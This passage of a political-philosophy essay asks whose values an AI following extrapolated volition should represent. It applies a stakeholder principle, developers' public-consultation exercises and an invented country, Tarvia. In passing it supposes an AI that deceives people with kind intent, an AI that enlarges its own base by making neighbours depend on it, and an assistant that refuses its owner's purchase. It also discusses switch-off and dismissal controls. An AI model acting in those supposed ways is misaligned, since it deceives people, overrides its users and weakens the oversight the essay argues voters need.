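This has some historical support. As Baum notes, women first gained the vote in several countries because men voted to give it to them. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a national referendum in 1959, then accepted it by about two to one in 1971. The male electorate did widen itself, but in the meantime it governed women who had no national vote. A defender of a narrow base could say that extrapolation would remove the delay, since the men of 1959 would have voted differently if they had known more. Perhaps they would have, but nobody could verify this without running the extrapolation.

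The rules for handling disagreement could also stop a base from widening. If positive changes need broad agreement, a determined minority could keep newcomers out. Bostrom warns that an ungenerous blocking vote might leave animals or digital minds without protection. Yudkowsky came to think that a sufficiently strong majority should be able to rewrite the starting rules, which would make it easier both to add members and to remove them. He admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he declines to rule this out in advance. His remedy is a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but could not alter the outcome.

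A narrow base would affect the reflection itself. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people change one another's minds as they grow up together. If the base contained only men, the AI could still give them facts about women, but women would not take part in the imagined conversation as people whose views develop and whose agreement matters.

The members might also decide to protect outsiders without giving them a say. Arbital argues that animal-rights activists need not seize control of the AI, because once a superintelligence could meet people's needs, most people would gain little from hurting animals, and a small group with strong objections could prevent it. This is plausible for cruelty that benefits hardly anyone, but less so where members would gain a great deal by exploiting outsiders, for example through the labour of digital minds. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in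 AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret objects that such proposals have focused on what humans would want, and proposes a "sentientist" version of extrapolated volition.

If reflection led everybody to the same values, the choice of base would hardly matter. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that a process starting from the commenter's own brain would arrive at the same ultimate answers. Including everyone would do no harm if this prediction is right, but people outside the base could lose a great deal if it is wrong, so uncertainty about convergence favours a wide base.

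The best reasons for a narrower group are practical. It is unclear what a chimpanzee would want if it knew more and reasoned better, since a creature that could follow moral arguments would hardly still be a chimpanzee. What the AI does will partly determine which people exist in the future. These are good reasons not to extrapolate the values of animals or future people directly, but they do not show that the interests of those beings matter less.

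If an AI extrapolates the values of whoever is alive, people also have an incentive to change who is alive. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Seth Baum, lists fertility policy and genocide among the ways people might change a society's make-up to influence an AI that follows its values. The Dayton agreement countered a similar incentive in Bosnia by using the prewar census. Designers could likewise use the population at an earlier date, but the AI would then have to reconstruct what the dead would have wanted.

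### Political justifications

Most research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, concerns much more ordinary machines, but it raises the same question. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) compare letting affected people choose an AI's values with leaving the choice to moral experts. If anyone could prove which values are correct, developers could use the proof to justify imposing them. Reasonable people disagree too deeply for that, so defenders of the democratic approach hope that giving everyone affected a say will provide a political justification instead of a theoretical one.

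One argument for this approach is that large groups make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is independently right 55 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters are rarely independent, and that experts could hold a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people are uncertain about.

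They find it more promising to argue that imposing values through an AI would be illegitimate coercion. This argument works only if an AI's alignment can coerce its users, this coercion would be illegitimate, a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and experts could not make it so. They are not sure that all of this holds, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies.

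These arguments can support different memberships. An AI that helps a hospital plan treatment may affect a patient who has never used it. Its alignment does not obviously coerce her, but it might coerce a doctor who has to work within its rules. Someone who dislikes one company's chatbot can often switch to another, but this would be impossible with a single superintelligence that governed the world, so in that extreme case the all-affected and all-subjected principles would both include every living person.

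In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), Travis LaCroix asks for whom a system is aligned and what is sacrificed. He adapts a framework from economics in which a principal, such as a client, delegates work to an agent, such as a lawyer. An AI can fail because its stated objective is wrong, because people cannot tell what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. The communities most affected by predictive policing software, for example, have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix calls such people stakeholders, in the broad sense that Bauböck rejects for his own principle. He thinks institutions will have to keep negotiating whose interests count. That avoids fixing a base permanently, but the institutions would still need a rule about who may take part in the negotiations.

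Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject volition as the standard. They want developers to train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let it adapt to different values only within those limits. Their objection to Yudkowsky would apply to any base. If an idealised humanity approved of some kindly meant deception, his AI would deceive people, and theirs would not. Fixed limits make the choice of members less important because no majority can vote to remove them. But somebody has to choose the limits, and Yudkowsky doubted that he could do this well. He wrote that if he laid down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong.

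### Whom AI developers have asked

Kazeev and Phan also complain that developers who claim to follow people's preferences actually follow those of whichever raters they could afford to hire. For example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers acknowledged in 2022 that the model had learned these contractors' preferences, shaped by the researchers' own instructions, and did not claim that the contractors were the right people to ask.

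Developers have since consulted wider groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The same year Meta and Stanford University held a Community Forum in which people discussed chatbots in small groups. Google DeepMind researchers described a series of group discussions in *STELA* (2024). OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it had asked people to judge its models' answers and compared their judgements with the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour.

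The last column of the table is an interpretation of whom each developer treated as a member.

| Exercise | People consulted | Test of membership it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, selected to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region | Living in the developer's own country |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Living in one of four countries chosen by the organisers |
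| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States | Belonging to a group whose concerns developers are likely to overlook |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Being human, at least in principle |

Anthropic's test resembles a residence rule, although people in other countries also use its models and are affected by them. Meta's four countries contain only about 8 per cent of the world's population. DeepMind's test is closer to the all-affected principle, with priority for people whose views might be outnumbered in an ordinary sample. OpenAI's test is the closest to Yudkowsky's base, but a sample of 1,000 drawn in proportion to world population would include roughly 175 people in India and only about 40 in the United States. Companies that recruit through online panels are unlikely to get such a sample.

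All four exercises collected the views people stated, and none extrapolated from them. Anthropic's participants voted on statements as they understood them at the time. Meta's forum gave people information and a chance to discuss it, so they knew somewhat more when they answered again, but the organisers still recorded what participants thought at that point. They did not try to predict what the same people would want after decades of learning, or if they were more like the people they wished to be. The companies also decided what to do with the answers, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes its participants' views suggested and declined others.

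## Whether a stake could set the boundary for an AI

No published work appears to use Bauböck's stakeholder principle to choose an extrapolation base, and he might reject parts of this application of it. Political theorists have applied the principle to other hard cases. For example, a 2022 collection on the boundary problem from the Institute for Futures Studies has a chapter on forced emigrants and the politics of their home countries.

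*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "stakeholder" as LaCroix does, for everyone an AI system affects, which leads back to the all-affected principle. For Bauböck, a stake is a stake in belonging to a polity, so anyone who applies his principle to an AI has to ask which community's future the AI would shape. The people with a stake in that community then make up the extrapolation base.

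Whether a stake could set the boundary for an AI depends on what the AI does. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists deciding who belongs to an electorate must also consider its *domain* (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its *scope* (which issues it may decide). A system that plans one city's bus routes and a system that controls the world's armies need different bases for membership, even if the same company built both. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) similarly distinguishes local systems, which follow the will of some people as a local government does, from global ones, which aim to follow the will of all humanity.

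### One AI for everyone

If a single superintelligence controlled the world's food supply and weapons, everyone's future would depend on how humanity governed itself through it. Everyone would then have a stake, so the stakeholder test would include all living humans. Yudkowsky proposed the same group, for other reasons, as the people whose wishes should guide such an AI, and the version of his proposal on Arbital keeps that group.

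The stakeholder principle adds little to the case for including adults, but it includes babies in their own right. Yudkowsky's argument about fighting over the AI includes them only because adults care about them. Bauböck would leave animals out. He remarks that even a polity of all human beings would have a boundary, because it could in principle include other animals and does not.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the question of whether individuals or states should be represented when people choose principles for AI. If each state had one place, an Icelander's wishes would count more than 3,000 times as much as an Indian's. The stakeholder test favours individuals, because a stake belongs to a person. But if all eight billion people were represented individually, the AI could easily overrule Icelanders about fishing in their own waters, which their parliament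 now regulates. Icelanders would have almost no power over Iceland, even though their share of power over the world was fair. The AI therefore needs limits on what it decides for whom, as well as the right list of members.

### An AI for one state

Tarvia is an invented country whose parliament wants an AI to draft long-term plans for pensions, hospitals, energy and water. The AI is meant to follow what Tarvians would want if they knew more and reasoned better, so parliament has to decide who counts as Tarvian. Fifteen million people have some connection with the country.

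| Group | Number | Citizenship law | Residence | Stake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident citizens | 10m | in | in | in |
| Settled foreigners | 1m | out | in | in |
| Temporary workers | 0.2m | out | in | out |
| Emigrants | 1.2m | in | out | in |
| Emigrants' children abroad | 0.6m | in | out | in |
| Emigrants' grandchildren abroad | 2m | in | out | out |
| **Members of the base** | | **13.8m** | **11.2m** | **12.8m** |

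Citizenship law produces the largest base because Tarvian citizenship passes by descent with no generational limit. More than a quarter of the people in this base live abroad, and it leaves out a million foreigners who have settled in Tarvia. A residence rule includes these foreigners, but it also includes a fruit picker who will leave in October and excludes a woman who works abroad and plans to retire to her house in Tarvia. The stake test includes her and the settled foreigners but excludes the fruit picker. It also excludes emigrants' grandchildren if neither they nor their parents have ever lived in Tarvia.

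The choice of base can decide what the AI does. Suppose it acts only if at least 75 per cent of the base would agree, and it is considering moving money from cultural centres abroad to hospitals at home. Assume for simplicity that everyone in Tarvia would support this on reflection and everyone abroad would oppose it. The plan fails with the citizenship base, where 10 million of 13.8 million people (72 per cent) would be in favour, because that base includes citizens who have never lived in Tarvia. It passes with the stake test, where 11 million of 12.8 million (86 per cent) would be in favour.

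The grandchildren would keep their passports if they were left out of the base, and a place in the base is closer to a vote than to a passport. This comparison creates a problem for the emigrants' children, because Bauböck would let them inherit citizenship but not vote until they had lived in Tarvia. A base that followed the voting rules would exclude them, which would reduce it to 12.2 million. It would also exclude every resident child.

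It seems better to include both groups. Children cannot vote because they do not yet understand enough about politics, and extrapolation would supply the missing understanding. The emigrants' children lack a vote because their interest in Tarvia is only potential. But an AI that plans fifty years ahead will help determine what sort of country they could move to.

Everyone in the base should count equally, for the same reasons that favour equal votes over votes proportional to stakes. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's proposal to weigh how strongly people feel. Strong feelings for Tarvia would not get a foreign admirer into the base, but under his proposal a passionate emigrant could outweigh several indifferent residents.

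### What Tarvia owes to outsiders

People outside the base still have other claims under Bauböck's three principles. People whose interests a decision affects have a claim to be heard. People subject to a government have a claim to equal protection of their rights and may contest its decisions. Only stakeholders have a claim to citizenship. If the AI proposed to house temporary workers in unsafe barracks, the fruit picker could therefore challenge the plan in court, even though nobody had extrapolated her wishes.

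Orland, a neighbouring country of 30 million people, lies downstream on the same river. If Tarvia added all of them to its base, they would hold about 70 per cent of the places and could decide Tarvia's policy on pensions as well as dams. Orlanders can instead claim a hearing before the decision. Bauböck thinks that affected people must be able to influence the choice itself, so compensation after the reservoir had filled would not be enough. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent members of the public who lack technical knowledge. These representatives or Orland's government could examine the alternatives the AI had considered, and Tarvia's parliament would have to answer their objections.

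Parliament might instead give Orlanders a small share of the base. The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi has proposed something comparable for existing states. Non-residents would elect some members of every national parliament, and states that control a larger share of the world's income would have to give them more seats. Bauböck objects that these delegates would help set the agenda, which he thinks only a polity's own members should do. He is more open to giving outsiders a say, or even a vote, on a particular question that members have already put on the agenda.

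This distinction would be hard to keep inside an extrapolation, because the AI would work out from its members' wishes which problems to take up. Even a small share of the base would give Orlanders some influence over everything Tarvia's AI chose to consider. Consulting them about specific plans instead would avoid this.

A hearing does not help Orland if, after long reflection, the Tarvians would still prefer to keep the water. Orland also needs limits that the Tarvians' volition cannot override. Kazeev and Phan defend their fixed limits by arguing that almost any goal requires accurate information, honesty and predictable rules. People who agree on little else could accept such limits. But an honest and competent AI could still empty Orland's reservoirs if the law it followed allowed this. Orland would need a guarantee about the water itself, such as a treaty that fixes a minimum flow.

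### Members of two bases

Suppose Orland builds a similar AI, and that 300,000 of Tarvia's emigrants and 150,000 of their children live in Orland. These 450,000 people have a stake in both countries, so they belong in both bases. If Orland's base has 30 million members and nobody else overlaps, the two bases have 42.8 million memberships, held by 42.35 million people. Counting some people in both bases is no more unfair than the Turkish baker having votes in both Romania and Turkey, as long as each AI plans only for its own country.

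If the two governments merged the bases to plan a joint project such as a shared dam, however, the dual members would make up about 1 per cent of the people but hold 2 per cent of the places. The merged base should count each of them once, as European law requires in elections to the European Parliament. If each country has to consent separately, the dual members can stay in both bases, because nobody adds the places together. They would still influence both sides of the negotiation, much as a German-Italian helps choose two of the governments in the Council of the European Union.

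Extrapolation, unlike a ballot, could also assign a dual member two conflicting views. Yudkowsky's AI would model how people influence one another, so its prediction for each person would depend on her companions. Tarvia's AI would model a dual member growing up among Tarvians, while Orland's would model her among Orlanders, and the two predictions might differ about the dam. It is not clear that either would be her real volition, and she might endorse neither if asked.

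### Dependence that the AI creates

Tarvia's AI could change who depends on Tarvia. Suppose it builds power stations that produce electricity so cheaply that Orland closes its own, and ten years later Orland's hospitals cannot run without Tarvian power. If dependence gives people a claim to membership, the AI has added Orland's 30 million people to its own base. It could also shrink the base, for example by paying emigrants a lump sum in place of their Tarvian pensions, which would cut one of their remaining ties to Tarvia.

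Bauböck raises a similar difficulty about the rival principles, which define a people as whoever a government affects or coerces. On that definition, the government creates the people who are supposed to authorise it. Owen objected in correspondence that a group can choose its laws because those laws will bind it, just as a person can choose what to promise because the promise will bind her. Bauböck replies that the person exists before she makes any promise, and that a people must likewise exist before it binds itself by law.

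Tarvia can avoid the circle by counting ties to the country, such as birth, residence or a parent's residence, and ignoring reliance on the AI's services. Parliament should keep control of these rules so that the AI cannot rewrite them. The Orlanders would still have a grievance, but giving them places in Tarvia's base would be the wrong remedy. Bauböck makes this point about Algeria, which France treated as part of its own territory until 1962. If subjection to French law had determined membership, Algerians would have had a claim to equal citizenship in France but not to independence. Orland similarly needs its own power stations again, or a secure contract, to go on governing itself.

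This reply holds only while Orland could still manage without Tarvia. If the dependence became permanent, the two countries would share part of their future whether they liked it or not, and they would need a common institution to govern the electricity supply. The stake test could then determine who belonged to that institution, but not when the dependence had become permanent.

### A place in the base is not a vote

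For Bauböck, a wise and kind monarch's government is not democratic, even if it listens to everyone and obeys independent courts, because the people did not choose it. An AI that acted on extrapolated volition might treat people just as well, but they would have no more control over it than over the monarch. Being in the base gives people no power to act, because the AI predicts what a Tarvian would want and acts on that prediction even if she has never heard of the AI.

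This objection threatens the whole case for the stake test. A kind monarch who wants to know people's interests has no reason to consult only stakeholders. She should consider everyone her decisions affect, including the Orlanders downstream. Bauböck's reason for a narrower group is that its members govern themselves, which they would not do if Tarvia's AI ruled like this monarch. The all-affected principle would then be the better guide to whose interests the AI should consider.

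The stake test therefore makes sense only if voters control the AI. In Bauböck's account, a political community first includes all its stakeholders, its voters then elect a government, and the government then adopts policies. In Tarvia the AI could help with the last step. Voters might authorise it for five years at a time, and parliament could reject any of its plans or switch it off. The extrapolation would then be advice about what Tarvians would want on reflection. The choice of base would still matter, since advice that ignored the settled foreigners would be misleading about the country's future.

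Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who could only switch the AI off, would provide much less control. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes *authorial* control of a government, which people have when they elect it or decide issues in referendums, from *editorial* control, which they have when they can contest what it does. The Last Judge would be one person with a single editorial power. Bauböck thinks a self-governing people needs authorial control as well.

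Voters also need to be able to keep disagreeing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises extrapolated volition for implying that all moral disagreements come from a defect such as misunderstanding or too little time to think. Bauböck argues that ideologies that treat diversity as a defect to overcome may be hostile to democracy. Yudkowsky can answer that his AI would act only where people's volitions agree. But the AI itself would judge whether they agree, so Tarvia's parliament should be free to debate a question that the AI considers settled.

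### No other polity to belong to

Applying the stakeholder principle means comparing a person's ties to several polities. If an AI governed everyone, there would be no other polities to compare, and everyone would be a member simply because the AI governed them. Bauböck quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that a sovereign world state "would be the end of all citizenship".

People would also have no way to leave. Bauböck uses the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that members of an organisation can respond to bad decisions through *voice* (complaining or voting) or *exit* (leaving). If leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain, but Bauböck thinks complaints lose their force if nobody can leave. Steingrüber and Baum make a related argument that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its owner if she can use another assistant or go to the butcher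 herself, but would coerce her if she could shop only through that assistant.

One reply is to limit a global AI to problems that no state can solve alone, such as pandemics, and leave the rest to existing polities. Bauböck's defense of local government gives a reason for such layers. If a country had only a national parliament, the people of each region would be a permanent minority in decisions about their own region. Icelanders would be in the same position under an unlimited global AI. If the AI were limited, they would be counted with the rest of humanity on pandemics but would govern their own fisheries.

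In the European Union, one possible model for global membership, people become citizens through citizenship of a member state. Applied globally, this rule would exclude several million stateless people, who arguably need protection most. A global base should therefore include people directly, regardless of their citizenship.

Even then, Bauböck would probably object. He rejects a self-governing global people, even a federal one, because its parts would depend on the whole. He might accept an AI that worked more like an international agency, with separate states still deciding which problems to give it. People would then still have other polities to join, but moving to one would not free them from the AI's decisions on the matters it controlled. An Icelander who disliked its pandemic rules, for example, could not escape them by moving to Norway. Bauböck's objection implies that including everyone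 would not make unlimited global rule legitimate, but it gives no reason to leave anyone off the list.

### Residents who never applied

Under Bauböck's rules, a settled foreigner becomes a citizen only if she applies. An extrapolation requires no application, so it could use the wishes of all one million settled foreigners in Tarvia without any of them having agreed. If half of them would apply for citizenship and the AI included only those, the base would have 12.3 million members, and the foreigners' share would fall from 7.8 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

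The AI could not solve the problem by predicting who would apply if they knew more and reasoned better, because those predictions would not amount to applications. An engineer who always meant to return to Orland has not consented just because the AI's model of her would have.

But Bauböck's reasons for requiring an application are weaker here. A place in the base need not last for life or bring taxes and military service. It could end when someone moved away, as city membership does, and Bauböck accepts automatic membership for cities.

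Inclusion has its own drawback, because the AI would need a detailed model of someone's mind to extrapolate what she would want. A refugee who had fled a police state might find that intolerable, and so might many citizens. Tarvia should therefore include all settled foreigners by default and let everyone, including citizens, refuse. Those who refused would keep their votes and their legal protection. The base would then have at most 12.8 million members.

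This default helps people who would not apply, perhaps because they work long hours or distrust officials. It also treats silence as consent, which Bauböck does not accept for citizenship. That seems tolerable for advice that voters can reject, but much less so if the AI's conclusions were binding on everyone.

### The builder's list

Whoever builds the AI can give it a different list of members. A company might treat its customers as the people of Tarvia, or a government might leave out a minority it disliked. Steingrüber and Baum argue that when an AI's rules coerce someone, whoever set the rules is the coercer and the AI is only the means. They also describe a bootstrapping problem. A democratic procedure for choosing an AI's values already rests on values, such as equality among participants, and someone affected by the AI may reasonably reject those values.

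Every first electoral roll raises the same difficulty, and Arrhenius's answer applies here too. People can check the list against a principle, whoever wrote it. The stake test suits such checking fairly well because it relies on public facts such as birth, residence and parentage. A settled foreigner missing from Tarvia's base could go to court with fifteen years of rent receipts, which would not help her if membership depended on the builder's opinion of her wisdom or loyalty.

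A court could confirm that her name was on the list, but not whether it affected the AI's decisions. LaCroix describes this problem, which economists call *non-verifiability*. People may be able to observe what an agent does even though a third party, such as a court, cannot verify it. Tarvia would need independent inspectors with access to the system, who could remove a group from the base in a trial run and see whether the results changed. This test could still mislead, because removing a group whose wishes matched everyone else's would not change the results.

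The list is also only one of the builder's choices. Bachmann and colleagues identify many others, including whether to build the system at all, what data it learns from and what it optimises. A builder could accept all 12.8 million members and then train the AI mostly on the writings of rich ones. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically how much weight each group should have at each stage, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The stake test could also help to choose the council's members, but it would not make the builder obey the council.

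### When the boundary would be principled

The stake test applies only where there is a polity, and most AI systems do not serve one. The users of a commercial chatbot live in many countries and do not govern themselves together through it, so they have no common political future in which anyone could hold a stake. The all-affected principle is a better guide for the chatbot's developers.

For an AI that does serve a polity, the boundary would be principled under these conditions:

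1. The AI plans only what the polity may decide for itself. If it also controlled Orland's water, Tarvia's stakeholders would be governing Orland.
2. Membership depends on ties that exist apart from the AI, and the same rule applies to everyone. People can change the rule by law, but the AI cannot.
3. Voters authorise the AI and can dismiss it. Otherwise there is no good reason to consult stakeholders and ignore other people it affects.
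4. Outsiders have a hearing before decisions that affect them, and the members' volition cannot override their basic protections.
5. Anyone may refuse to let the AI model her mind, without losing her rights.
6. Independent inspectors can check both the list and how the AI uses it, and people left out can challenge their exclusion.

A state with honest elections and strong courts could meet most of these conditions, although nobody yet knows how to carry out the inspection reliably. The state would probably need to change its citizenship law first. Tarvia could not simply copy its register of citizens, because the register includes two million people without a stake and omits a million who have one.

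A global AI would not need such a register, since everyone would be a member. The third condition would be harder to meet, because no institution could hold a vote of all humanity or dismiss the AI on humanity's behalf.
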